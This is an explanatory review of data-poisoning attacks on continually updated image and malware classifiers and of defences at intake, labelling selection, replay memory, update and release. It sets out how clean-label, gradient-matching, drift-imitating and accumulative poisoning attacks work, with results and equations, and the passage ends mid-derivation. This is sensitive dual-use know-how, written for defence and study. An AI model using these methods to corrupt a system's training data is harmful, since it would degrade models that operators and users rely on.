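# Where to Place Defences Against Data Poisoning in Continual and Active Learning

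## What is a continually updated learning system, and where can a defence sit in it?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts using examples. In the standard setup, the developer collects a dataset, trains the model once and releases it. A continually updated system keeps learning after release. New data come in, some are used for further training, and a revised model replaces the old one.

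Developers retrain models repeatedly because new data comes to differ from the data they first trained on. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a detector of malicious apps on one year of data. Within six months its F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that falls with both missed malware and false alarms, dropped from 0.99 to 0.76. Their remedy was to have analysts label selected new apps and then retrain the detector. Some products are now updated much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the software company Cursor, describes a coding model that they update from users' reactions as often as every five hours.

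The incoming data also give an attacker a way to influence the model. Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain them on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in the sensor signals. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector miss a real attack later. Since the operator cannot simply stop retraining, the defence has to sit somewhere between the arrival of the data and the release of the updated model: at intake, at selection for labelling, at entry to stored memory, inside the update, or between update and release.

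### Online, continual and active learning

Online learning updates a model after each new example or small batch. The usual procedure is online gradient descent, which Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, write as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the weights at step $t$, $x_t$ the new example, $y_t$ its label, and $\ell$ the loss, which grows with the model's error. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the update takes a small step in the opposite direction, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$.

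Each set of weights is the starting point for the next, and Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, drew out what this means for security. Altering one example changes every later model, and the order of the data matters. The chain rule gives the effect of example $x_i$ on a later model $\theta_t$ as a product:

$$\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial x_i} = J_t\, J_{t-1} \cdots J_{i+2}\; \frac{\partial \theta_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}$$

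Each $J_s$ is the derivative of the weights $\theta_s$ with respect to the weights one step earlier. The rightmost factor is the immediate effect, and the others carry it through the later updates. An attacker who knows the whole stream can therefore work out where an altered example would do the most damage.

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, usually without full access to the earlier ones. A new task may bring new classes, or familiar classes under new conditions. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites weights that the old tasks relied on. Designers have to balance stability (keeping performance on old data) against plasticity (the capacity to learn from new data). *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes two research communities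 with opposite priorities. Work on streaming data, which is close to online learning, prioritises quick adaptation and accepts the loss of old knowledge, while work on continual learning prioritises retention.

Cossu and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of drift, meaning genuine change over time in the data a system receives. Virtual drift introduces unfamiliar inputs but leaves earlier answers valid, while real drift changes the right answer for familiar inputs. For a shop's image classifier, a new style of shoe going on sale causes virtual drift, and moving trainers from "sportswear" to "footwear" causes real drift.

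Two remedies for forgetting matter for what follows. One is a replay memory, a small store of past examples that the system mixes into later training. The other is a penalty on moving the weights. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, put a broad family of such methods into one formula, the regularised update:

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \Big[\, L_t(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\theta - \theta_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(\theta - \theta_{t-1}) \Big]$$

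The first term, $L_t(\theta)$, is the average loss over the examples in the new task. The second is half the squared distance from the previous weights $\theta_{t-1}$, weighted by a matrix $H_t$. The designer chooses $H_t$, which determines how strongly a change in each direction is penalised. If $H_t$ is zero, the model trains on the new data with no penalty, and as $H_t$ grows without limit, the weights stay at $\theta_{t-1}$.

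*A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a Bayesian interpretation of this penalty. It treats what the model learned from the old tasks as a prior belief about the weights, and approximates that prior by a bell curve centred on the old values. This gives a quadratic penalty that is steepest for the weights that the old tasks constrained most tightly.

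The regularised update becomes exactly one gradient step when its loss is replaced by a linear approximation at the current weights and $H_t$ is set to the identity matrix divided by $\eta$. Lowering the learning rate therefore protects the model in much the same way as raising the penalty, and either one, applied uniformly, slows learning from honest data as well as poisoned data.

Active learning lets the model choose which unlabelled samples go to annotators, using a scoring rule called the acquisition function. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three common ones, all of which favour samples the model is unsure about. Entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ over the predicted class probabilities $p_k$, margin is the gap between the two likeliest classes, and least confidence uses only the top probability. Suppose a model gives one image probabilities of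 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 over three classes, and another 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The entropies are about 0.11 and 1.08 and the margins 0.97 and 0.05, so all three rules send the second image for labelling first. Other acquisition functions select images far from anything already labelled, or typical members of a dense cluster.

Most research on continual learning assumes that new data arrive with labels attached. *TypiCore* (Szűcs, Jacsev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is rarely true of real data streams, and *Active Learning for Continual Learning* (Park, Park and Lee, 2025) gives the example of fraud detection, where only a specialist can label a new pattern. Park and colleagues define the combined problem as choosing, at each task, a subset of the unlabelled data within the labelling budget, so that the model trained on it makes the fewest errors over all tasks so far. Keeping errors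 low on earlier tasks is difficult because ordinary acquisition functions favour novel data. On a standard image benchmark, Park and colleagues found that this could cause so much forgetting that the model did worse than with random selection.

### One month's images, step by step

For example, an image classifier that already works well might receive 100,000 new images a month, of which an attacker has poisoned 500 (0.5%). The operator can afford to label 10,000 (10%), and the annotators are honest. Zhi and colleagues also used these poisoning and labelling ratios in their experiments.

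Outsiders have the easiest access at the point where unlabelled images arrive. Zhi and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter incoming images before they join the pool of candidates but cannot reach the original training set, which would usually take an insider. A defence here is an intake filter, a sanitisation step that rejects suspicious samples before the system uses them. It can examine each image alone, or compare it with the rest of the batch or with a trusted set, data the defender believes the attacker could not have tampered with.

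Wang and colleagues (2019) model a filter as a set of permitted samples, and the filter discards everything outside that set. The simplest filter limits the length of the input vector. Two others measure a sample's distance from the centre of its class, which requires knowing its label. In the running example, the sample has no label yet, so these filters must use the label the model predicts or wait for the annotators to label it.

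The acquisition function then ranks the surviving images, and the top 10,000 are sent for labelling. If the intake filter removed nothing, a random selection would include 50 poisoned images on average. The actual number depends on how the poisoned images score, and could be anything from none to all 500, or 5% of the month's labelled data. The attacker cannot control the ranking directly but, with enough knowledge of the model, can design images to score well. A defence here can use the scores, the internal features that the model computes for each image, and the make-up of the selected group, such as whether one contributor supplied an unusual share of it.

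In manual labelling, a person looks at every selected image, which is already a partial check. Annotators will notice a crude mark pasted on a picture. But in a clean-label attack, every altered sample keeps its correct label, so annotators have no wrong label to find and will pass the sample if the alteration is too faint to see. In other systems, labelling may be automatic. NIST mentions malware classifiers, where attackers can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures supply the labels. An attacker who can influence the annotators or the signatures can corrupt the labels too.

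Next, some of the labelled images enter the replay memory. *DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) fills a buffer of recent samples using a simple rule called reservoir sampling. A memory with room for $m$ samples takes the first $m$, then admits the $n$-th arrival with probability $m/n$, replacing a randomly chosen one. This gives every sample the same chance of ending up in the memory. If the memory holds 2,000 images and 50 of the 10,000 are poisoned, about 10 poisoned images would end up in it.

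Even ten poisoned samples in the memory can do harm, because the system may train on them again every month for as long as they stay. A defence that screens samples before they enter the memory can compare each image and its label with what is already stored. It can also delay its decision, since the system doesn't have to admit a sample at once. Park and colleagues and Szűcs and colleagues both store samples only after training on them, and in such a system a check on the memory protects future updates but not the current one.

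The update mixes the new images with the stored ones and applies a training rule such as the two above. An attacker who controls only data has no further access at this stage. Tampering with weights or training code is a different kind of attack, which NIST classes under model control and source code control. The defender can now see the loss and gradient of each sample, which indicate how strongly each image would change the weights and in which direction. A robust update is a training step designed to limit that influence, so it doesn't need to decide which images are bad.

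Training produces a finished model that nobody is using yet. Before it replaces the old one, a release check tests it on held-out data or examines how it has changed. If it fails, the operator can use rollback, which restores a saved earlier version. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, propose this sequence for continual learning: save the weights, train, test for poison, and if the test is positive, restore the weights and skip the task. Cursor's engineers likewise run each new version through evaluation suites before they deploy it. A release check passes or fails the update as a whole, so in the running example, rejecting an update could also discard 9,950 clean images that the operator had paid to label.

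### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can reach

Studies of poisoning sort attackers into three groups by aim. Some want to make the classifier worse at everything, which NIST calls an availability attack. Some want a targeted error, such as the misclassification of one particular product, with the rest of the model's behaviour intact. Others plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern laid over the image. A backdoor attacker has to poison the training data and later present the trigger to the released model. NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring will usually reveal an availability attack, though perhaps only after the damage is done. Monitoring is much less useful for detecting the other two kinds of attack, because accuracy on normal images can stay the same.

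In a system that updates repeatedly, attackers also differ in when they want the model to fail. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish a semi-online attacker, who cares only about the final model, from a fully-online one, who tries to maximise the total harm across every model along the way. The monthly classifier is vulnerable to both. A competitor who wants it to serve customers badly all year is a fully-online attacker, while someone planning a single fraud in December is semi-online, because they need to corrupt only December's model.

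A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. A gray-box attacker is in between and might know the model's architecture but not its weights. Much of the theory assumes a white-box attacker, usually because a defence should not depend on secrecy. Wang and Chaudhuri add that attackers can often reverse-engineer a system's settings anyway.

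Attackers differ in their access to data as much as in their knowledge. Pawlak and colleagues compared six earlier attacks on continual learning and found that four required access to several tasks in the sequence and four required access to the model. Their own attacker has neither, can corrupt only one task, and knows nothing about the tasks before or after it. Hu and Duan classify attacks by how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large each alteration may be, and whether the alterations push the data consistently in one direction or only add noise.

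How strongly a result counts as evidence depends on these assumptions. An attack that works with little access is strong evidence of danger, and a defence that holds against a white-box attacker is strong evidence of safety. The evidence is weaker when an attack needs extensive access, or when a defence has been tested only against an attacker with little access. For example, the attack by Zhi and colleagues needs the current weights, so it is a more remote threat to a company that keeps its weights private than to one that publishes them.

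### Detection, cost and adaptation

Three yardsticks allow a comparison between defences that sit in different places.

Detection is measured by how much poison a defence catches and how many false alarms it raises. For example, an intake filter might catch 90% of the 500 poisoned images and wrongly reject 1% of the 99,500 clean ones. It would then remove 450 poisoned images and 995 clean ones, so more than two-thirds of the images it rejects would be clean. A robust update may flag nothing, in which case the fair substitute is how often the attack still succeeds.

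A defence can require extra computation, labels and storage, and can add delay. In a live stream, extra computation can make the system miss data it would otherwise learn from. Arockiaraj and colleagues define $\rho$ as the computation a method needs to learn from every incoming batch, divided by the computation available. When $\rho$ exceeds 1, the method skips on average $\rho - 1$ batches for each one it learns from. If an update only just keeps pace with the stream, a defence that triples its computation would leave two out of every three batches unused.

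Delay itself lowers accuracy. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) held back the labels on a large photograph stream, and accuracy fell from 20.2% with no delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. About half of the loss had appeared by step 10. At 128 images a step, 100 steps is 12,800 images, or roughly four days of intake in the running example. The photograph stream may well drift faster than a shop's catalogue, so the size of the drop will not carry over, but a defence that holds images for a week of inspection imposes this kind of delay. Botos and colleagues recovered part of the loss by replaying the stored examples that most resembled the newest unlabelled ones. More recently, Arockiaraj and colleagues addressed the computational side with a low-compute classifier update on every batch and occasional deeper training. They gained 9.67 percentage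 points on average over the strongest method that relied on gradient training alone.

The effect on adaptation is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a defence can score perfectly on detection by rejecting everything. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives standard measures of forgetting and intransigence, both of which use $a_{k,j}$, the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $k$. Forgetting of task $j$ is the best past accuracy on that task minus $a_{k,j}$. Intransigence, the failure to learn new material, is $a^*_k - a_{k,k}$, where $a^*_k$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference model trained on all the tasks together. If the reference model classifies 90% of this month's new products correctly and the defended classifier 82%, intransigence is 8 percentage points.

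Some of those 8 points would be there without any defence, so the useful comparison is between the same system with and without the defence, on a stream that contains no poison. The operator loses any accuracy the defence removes in that test every month, even when nobody attacks.

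## Why is poison harder to spot in a system that keeps learning?

Developers who train a model once can examine the whole dataset before training starts. Most defences for this setting assume that poison makes up a small share of the data, so they look for samples that differ from the majority. Operators of a continually updated system have to check the data one update at a time, and an attacker who supplies little of the data overall may supply most of the data for one update. Operators also expect the data to change, so a change does not prove there was an attack. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so an attacker can spread the damage over many updates that each look harmless.

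### Filling most of one update

Pawlak and colleagues measured how much harm their single-task attacker could do with ordinary image corruptions such as blur. They split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each, and poisoned the third. In the attack they call BASE, the attacker blurs every training image in the task. In BAIT, the attacker blurs every image in one of the two classes. The model can then easily separate the classes by blur, without learning what either looks like. Both are clean-label attacks. The images blurred in BAIT are only 10% of all the training images, but they make up half of one update.

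Pawlak and colleagues compared joint training, in which the model learns all ten classes at once, with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a continual-learning method that keeps no old examples. LwF trains the model on new images and penalises it when its outputs on those images differ from the previous version's outputs. The table gives the final accuracy on clean test images, in per cent.

| Training | Attack | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks |
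|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | None | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| Joint | BASE | 94.1 | 0.1 | 93.1 |
| Joint | BAIT | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 |
| LwF | None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 |
| LwF | BASE | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 |
| LwF | BAIT | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 |

In joint training, the damage stayed within the poisoned classes, but under LwF, BAIT lowered accuracy by 18.5 percentage points on the earlier tasks and 13.7 on the later ones. Pawlak and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a jointly trained model learns from clean images of the other classes alongside the poisoned ones, while the continual learner trains on the poisoned task alone.

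The harm varied with the method and the dataset. BASE had little effect on the other CIFAR-10 tasks, but on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes per task, it lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on the earlier tasks and 7.3 on the later ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which uses the regularised update, lost 7.9 points on the earlier CIFAR-10 tasks under BAIT and none on the later ones. However, its overall accuracy was only 18.2% without any attack, so it had little room to fall.

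The attacker also needs nearly complete control over the classes they corrupt. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, BAIT was much weaker when it blurred 80% of the images in the chosen classes instead of all of them. For the shop's classifier, 500 blurred photos scattered among 100,000 would therefore do little. The danger is greater for a system that makes small updates, each built around one supplier's products, because that supplier could blur every photo of several classes.

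Monitoring accuracy does not reliably reveal such an attack. A system that keeps no old data usually gets its validation set by holding back part of the new task, so if the task is poisoned, the validation set is too. Pawlak and colleagues found reasonable validation accuracy under every version of the attack but much lower accuracy on clean test images, which a real operator would not have. Suppose all the kettle photos arrive blurred and all the toaster photos arrive sharp. A model that has learned only to check for blur will do well on the held-back photos, then label a customer's sharp photo of a kettle as a toaster. Something close to this happened in one CIFAR-10 run, where the final model almost never predicted the blurred class and predicted its sharp partner far too often. Operators also cannot know in advance how accurate a model should be on classes that are new to it, so Pawlak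 and colleagues instead test for unusual changes in the model's internal activations.

Adding a replay memory of 2,000 stored examples kept accuracy on the earlier and later CIFAR-10 tasks within a point of the run without an attack, but BASE and BAIT still ruined or damaged accuracy on the poisoned task. Pawlak and colleagues warn against relying on this protection because their attacker poisons only one task. They therefore assume that everything already in the memory is clean, which a real operator can't be sure of.

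Stronger regularisation, another possible remedy because it makes a model change less, moved the harm from future tasks to past ones without reducing it when Pawlak and colleagues tested BAIT on CIFAR-100. They varied the weight of LwF's penalty. At a weight of 1, the attacked model lost 3.1 points on past tasks and 12.6 on future ones. At a weight of 10, it lost 7.1 points on past tasks and 7.4 on future ones. The average loss over the five unpoisoned tasks was about 7 points in both cases. One likely reason for the greater loss on past tasks is that a model with a stronger penalty remembers more of them, so the attack can make it forget more. Another may be that LwF applies its penalty on the new images, half of which are blurred. The poison has no effect only when the penalty is strong enough to stop the model from learning at all.

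Other attackers need less control over the data but more knowledge of the system. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, begin with a crude method of making a model forget an old task: put examples of that task into a later one with the wrong labels. They then look for a subtler set of images with the same effect. The attacker takes images $X'$ from the new task, keeps their correct labels $Y_{\text{new}}$, and adjusts the pixels slightly to solve

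$$\min_{X'}\; \mathrm{dist}\Big(\nabla_\theta L(X', Y_{\text{new}}),\; \nabla_\theta L(X_{\text{old}}, Y_{\text{wrong}})\Big)$$

Correctly labelled new images can act as poison if their gradient matches the one that mislabelled old examples would produce, because training on them then changes the model's weights in the same direction. An attacker may need to insert only a small amount of poison, such as 1% of the task's data, but must have the model's weights and examples of the old task. Liu and Ditzler tested this attack on regularised learners and on one that replays generated examples. It could make the model forget the chosen task while other tasks seemed unaffected, and filters had more trouble detecting this poison than mislabelled examples.

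The attack in *BrainWash* (2023), by Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, requires the trained model and the clean data of the latest task, but no old data and no knowledge of the victim's continual-learning method. The attacker uses the model to reconstruct approximate examples of earlier tasks, then alters the latest task's data so that training on them raises the error on those reconstructions. A "reckless" version makes no attempt to preserve accuracy on the latest task, while a "cautious" one keeps it high so that the operator has less reason to suspect a problem. Both versions reduced accuracy on earlier tasks in tests covering five regularised methods and three datasets.

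Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) attacked generative replay, in which a second model, the generator, imitates old examples in place of a stored memory. According to Pawlak and colleagues, the attacker needs data from only one task and no access to the model. The attacker changes the labels the classifier assigns by adding a pattern to the training images. The generator fails to reproduce this pattern, so its later imitations lead the classifier to switch labels, and forgetting increases. The harm appears only when replay begins, after the poisoned task is over.

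### Poison that looks like drift

Many systems for streaming data include a drift detector, a program that tracks the classifier's errors or the statistics of the incoming data. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) explains that the system usually responds to a first warning by storing recent samples and training a new classifier on them in the background. At a second, stronger signal, the new classifier replaces the old one. An attacker who can imitate drift can therefore make the system discard a good classifier and adopt one trained partly on the attacker's samples.

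Korycki and Krawczyk call such an imitation adversarial drift and distinguish two forms. In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts isolated bad samples, for example with wrong labels. These do not usually set off a false alarm, but they can slow or distort the response to genuine drift. In a concept-based attack, the inserted samples form a coherent pattern, such as a product category that does not exist. Tools that look for outliers will miss it, because the false samples resemble each other. This form can trigger a needless replacement of the model, or prevent a needed one by contradicting the real change. It also wastes money where labels are scarce, because a specialist has to spend time on a sample before recognising it as false.

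Standard detectors have no defence against this because they measure how far new data differ from old without examining what the new data contain. To distinguish genuine drift from attacks, Korycki and Krawczyk assume that drift becomes steadily more common in the stream, whereas attacks are intermittent and make up a small share of it. Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its inputs. For each batch, the detector computes the average reconstruction error, which rises when the data stop resembling what the network has learned. It then fits a line to recent errors to get a trend, and tests statistically whether one batch's trend helps to predict the next. If it does not, the detector reports drift.

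Poison could corrupt this network like any other, so Korycki and Krawczyk added two protections. One limits how much extreme samples can influence each training step. The other gives the network a model of noise and lets it switch off inputs that appear corrupted.

They tested the new detector against five established ones on 12 data streams of between one and ten million samples, pairing each detector with the same kind of decision-tree classifier. For instance-based attacks, they gave between 5% and 25% of the samples a random wrong label. The established detectors worked well enough at the lower rates, but at the higher ones accuracy in many cases approached random guessing. With the new detector, accuracy did not fall sharply on any stream. For concept-based attacks, they inserted between 10 and 100 false concepts of 250 samples each. These made up at most about 2.5% of a stream, yet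 with every established detector the classifier ended up worse than random guessing. The new detector lost more accuracy than under the instance-based attacks but remained well ahead. Without its two protections, a limit on extreme samples and a noise model, it was only slightly better than the established detectors. The limit helped more against isolated errors, and the noise model helped more against false concepts.

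These results show that a detector can separate some attacks from drift when the two behave differently. But the attacks were random label changes and artificially generated concepts, and none was designed to evade this detector. An attacker who knew the detector's assumption could introduce a false pattern gradually and never withdraw it.

### A limit on what regularised learners can guarantee

Hu and Duan proved in 2026 that learners using the regularised update described earlier are not always guaranteed to reach the right answer against an attacker this persistent. Their result depends on how they classify attacks. Let $T$ be the number of tasks in the sequence, $K$ the number the attacker poisons, and $M$ a limit on the average squared size of the alteration to a poisoned task.

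- An attack is frequent if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, as when the attacker always poisons one task in ten. It is infrequent if $K$ stays below some fixed number however long the sequence runs.
- An attack is bounded if $M$ grows more slowly than $T$, and unbounded if $M$ grows at least as fast as $T$.
- An attack is shifted if the alterations have a non-zero average, so that they push the data in some direction. It is non-shifted if they average to zero and only add scatter.

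A defence succeeds if the model's excess risk, the gap between its expected loss and that of the best possible model, falls to zero as tasks accumulate. Hu and Duan assume that every task draws on the same distribution, so no genuine drift can confuse the defender. If a guarantee is impossible in this easier case, it is also impossible in the general case, which allows drift.

| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result for regularised learners |
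|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | Convergence, with a check that compares consecutive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence, faster with a penalty designed for the worst-case noise |

The two positive results come with further conditions, such as a linear model. The proof of the first row needs only a model with a single weight, whose job is to estimate a fixed number $w^*$ from one noisy reading per task. The regularised update then becomes a weighted average of the new reading and the old estimate:

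$$w_t = (1-c_t)\,(w^* + \varepsilon_t + \eta_t) + c_t\, w_{t-1}$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is ordinary noise and $\eta_t$ is the attacker's alteration. The number $c_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the strength of the penalty, so choosing the penalty amounts to choosing $c_t$. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every reading. The average error after $T$ tasks is

$$\mathbb{E}[w_T - w^*] = \Delta + (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_T)\,(w_0 - w^* - \Delta)$$

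If the product of the $c_t$ shrinks to zero, the error approaches $\Delta$, and the model ends up where the attacker wants it. If the product does not shrink to zero, part of the error in the starting value $w_0$ remains for ever, even when nobody attacks. For example, let the true value be 10, the starting value 0 and the attacker's shift 1. With $c_t = 0.9$ for every update, the average estimate after 50 updates is 10.94, close to the attacker's 11. With $c_t = 0.999$, it is only 0.54, because the stronger penalty limits how much the model learns from any data, poisoned or clean.

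The algebra reflects an identification problem. Readings that centre on 11 could come from a true value of 10 and an attacker who adds 1, or from a true value of 11 and no attacker. Because the data are the same in both cases, no learner that had only these readings could tell them apart, whether or not it used a penalty. A trusted set could resolve the ambiguity, because a few readings that the attacker could not touch would centre on 10 if that were the true value.

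The second row of the table also covers attackers who add only random noise, but for a different reason. The final estimate is a weighted average of all the readings, and averaging over $T$ tasks can divide the variance of independent noise by at most $T$. If the attacker's noise has variance $M$, at least about $M/T$ remains, which never falls to zero when $M$ grows as fast as $T$.

The theorem proves that no guarantee is possible for some problems, but not for all. The attacker in the proof poisons every task, although the definition of a frequent attack also includes someone who poisons one in ten. Against this weaker attacker, the clean majority of tasks might expose the shift, but the proof does not settle whether a learner could use them. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee of converging to the right answer, not one of staying near it. In the example, once the influence of the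 starting value has faded, the error is no larger than the attacker's shift, so an attacker who can make only small changes does limited harm to this model.

Hu and Duan study attacks on overall performance, so their theorem does not cover backdoors or targeted errors. It also excludes learners that use a replay memory, although their experiments included one, iCaRL. It did better than EWC when the attacker shifted 10 of 100 tasks, but worse than the regularised methods when the attacker frequently added carefully chosen noise to the tasks.

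### Small biases that add up

The same one-weight model shows why a gradual attack is hard to notice. Suppose the estimate starts at the correct value of 10, the attacker again adds 1 to every reading, and $c_t$ is 0.9. The average error is 0.1 after one update, 0.65 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. No single update moves the average estimate by more than 0.1. A release check that compares each version with the previous one and tolerates changes of up to 0.15 would, on average, let all fifty through. Comparing the latest version with a much older one would reveal the whole movement, but genuine drift of the same size would look the same.

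An attacker can use early updates to a neural network to make it vulnerable to a later one. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack with two phases. In the accumulative phase, the attacker alters a series of batches in ways that barely affect accuracy but make the model fragile. A final trigger batch then does the damage in a single update, before anyone monitoring the system can react. Unlike a backdoor trigger, this trigger is a batch of training data.

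The method relies on a simple approximation. Let $g_{\text{val}}$ be the gradient of the loss on ordinary validation data and $g_{\text{trig}}$ the gradient on the trigger batch. One training step on the trigger batch, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the validation loss by about

$$-\eta\; g_{\text{val}}^\top g_{\text{trig}}$$

In a healthy model the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so the product is positive and the step lowers the loss on other data too. The attacker wants the product to be strongly negative, so that learning the trigger batch makes the model worse at everything else. The attacker therefore alters each earlier batch so that part of its gradient follows the gradient of the clean batch, which keeps accuracy up, and part moves the weights towards a state where the product is negative. This attacker must know the model's weights at every step.

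Pang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a network first trained on clean data for 40 epochs (passes through the dataset). When they altered only the trigger batch, changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 80.5%. When the accumulative phase came first, accuracy was still 81.2% just before the trigger batch but fell to 70.1% just after it. A monitor would have shown a dip of about two points, then a sudden drop of eleven. The attacker altered every image in each batch during the accumulative phase. When the attacker could alter only 10% of each batch, the trigger batch still lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

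Pang and colleagues also report a much larger fall, from 82.1% to 27.7% in one step, in a simulation of federated learning. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send in gradients instead of data. The attacker altered the gradients directly for 1,000 steps, which someone who can only submit images cannot do, so the loss of 11 points is more relevant to the systems considered here.

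Two years later, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, found that an older copy of the model can help to expose this kind of poison. The attacker tailors each altered image to the current weights, so the image affects an earlier version differently. Zhu and colleagues pass each incoming image $x$ through both versions and measure how far the predicted probabilities differ:

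$$\mathbb{D}\big(f(x;\theta_{t-k}),\; f(x;\theta_t)\big)$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the prediction of the model with weights $\theta$, $k$ is how far back the older version is, and $\mathbb{D}$ is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. On one network, with a version from 4 epochs earlier, the average difference was 0.43 for clean images and 0.73 for poisoned ones. With a version from 28 epochs earlier, it was 0.73 for clean images and 4.02 for poisoned ones. On a second type of network, the poisoned images did not stand out until the older version was from 28 epochs earlier, so an operator could easily choose a copy that is too recent.

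Zhu and colleagues used this measure to decide which images to correct. Their method makes small changes to suspicious images to reduce the model's loss on them, and stops once the difference falls below a threshold. In their CIFAR-10 test, an undefended model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.7% during the accumulative phase and to 50.4% after the trigger. With the correction, accuracy fell to 81.2% and then 77.3%. Gradient clipping, a much simpler defence that caps the size of each update, ended about two points lower, at 75.1%. The correction did little harm on a clean stream, where it reached 84.7% against 84.4% for ordinary training. Correcting every image, not just suspicious ones, reached only 77.2%.

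The attack in this test was less stealthy than the one Pang and colleagues described. The undefended model lost more than ten points before the trigger arrived, which an ordinary accuracy monitor should detect. Zhu and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows about the measure and keeps the difference between the two versions small. On an undefended model, the strictest version of this constraint cut the damage from the trigger batch from 30 points to 5.4. But the measure only works on poison tailored to the model's current weights, so it would miss an attacker who blurs every photo of a product without knowing anything about the model.

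## How well does filtering work when data arrive?

An intake filter is the earliest defence an operator can use, and the samples it rejects use no labelling budget, memory or training time. But the operator knows least at this point, because the new samples are unlabelled and the operator can judge what is normal only from older data.

### Three filter rules

In their 2019 study of online learning, Wang and colleagues compare three filter rules. For two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, each rule permits a sample $x$ with label $y$ if it meets one condition:

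$$\text{norm: } \|x\| \le R \qquad \text{centroid: } \|x-\mu_y\| \le \tau \qquad \text{slab: } \big|(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top (x-\mu_y)\big| \le \tau$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the two classes, $\mu_y$ is the mean of the class given by the sample's label, and the operator chooses the limits $R$ and $\tau$. The norm rule caps the length of the input vector. The centroid rule caps the input's distance from $\mu_y$, while the slab rule caps only the part of that distance that lies along the line joining the two class means. Centroid and slab filters also apply the norm cap.

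Suppose the centres are $(2,0)$ for the positive class and $(-2,0)$ for the negative class. The operator sets a centroid limit of 4.5 or a slab limit of 8. The two rules then disagree about both of these samples:

| Sample | Label | Centroid distance (limit 4.5) | Slab score (limit 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-2,0)$ | Positive, wrongly | 4.0, accepted | 16, rejected |
| $(1.5,5)$ | Positive, correctly | 5.02, rejected | 2, accepted |

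The first sample lies exactly where negative samples belong, so its label is almost certainly wrong, yet the centroid rule accepts it. The second, which might be a photo of a new product, is unusual in a way unrelated to the difference between the classes.

The slab rule can catch the first sample only because the label came from outside. If the operator filters before annotation and uses the model's predicted label, the sample at $(-2,0)$ counts as negative and passes both tests. The rule is therefore most useful where attackers influence the labels, as in a malware feed, and less useful for the shop's classifier, whose annotators are honest.

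### What the rules can guarantee

Wang and colleagues proved how far each rule restricts an attacker who knows the rule and wants to move the model's weights to a chosen target $\theta^*$. Their model is logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the input's features and turns it into a probability. One step of online gradient descent then becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{y\,x}{1+\exp(y\,\theta_t^\top x)}$$

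Every sample moves the weights in the direction $yx$, and the current model affects only the size of the step.

The norm rule limits the length of $x$ but leaves its direction free. The attacker can therefore always insert a sample that points from the current weights straight at the target. Each such sample removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the attacker gets within $\epsilon$ of the target once the number of poisoned samples $K$ satisfies

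$$K > C \log(\lambda/\epsilon)$$

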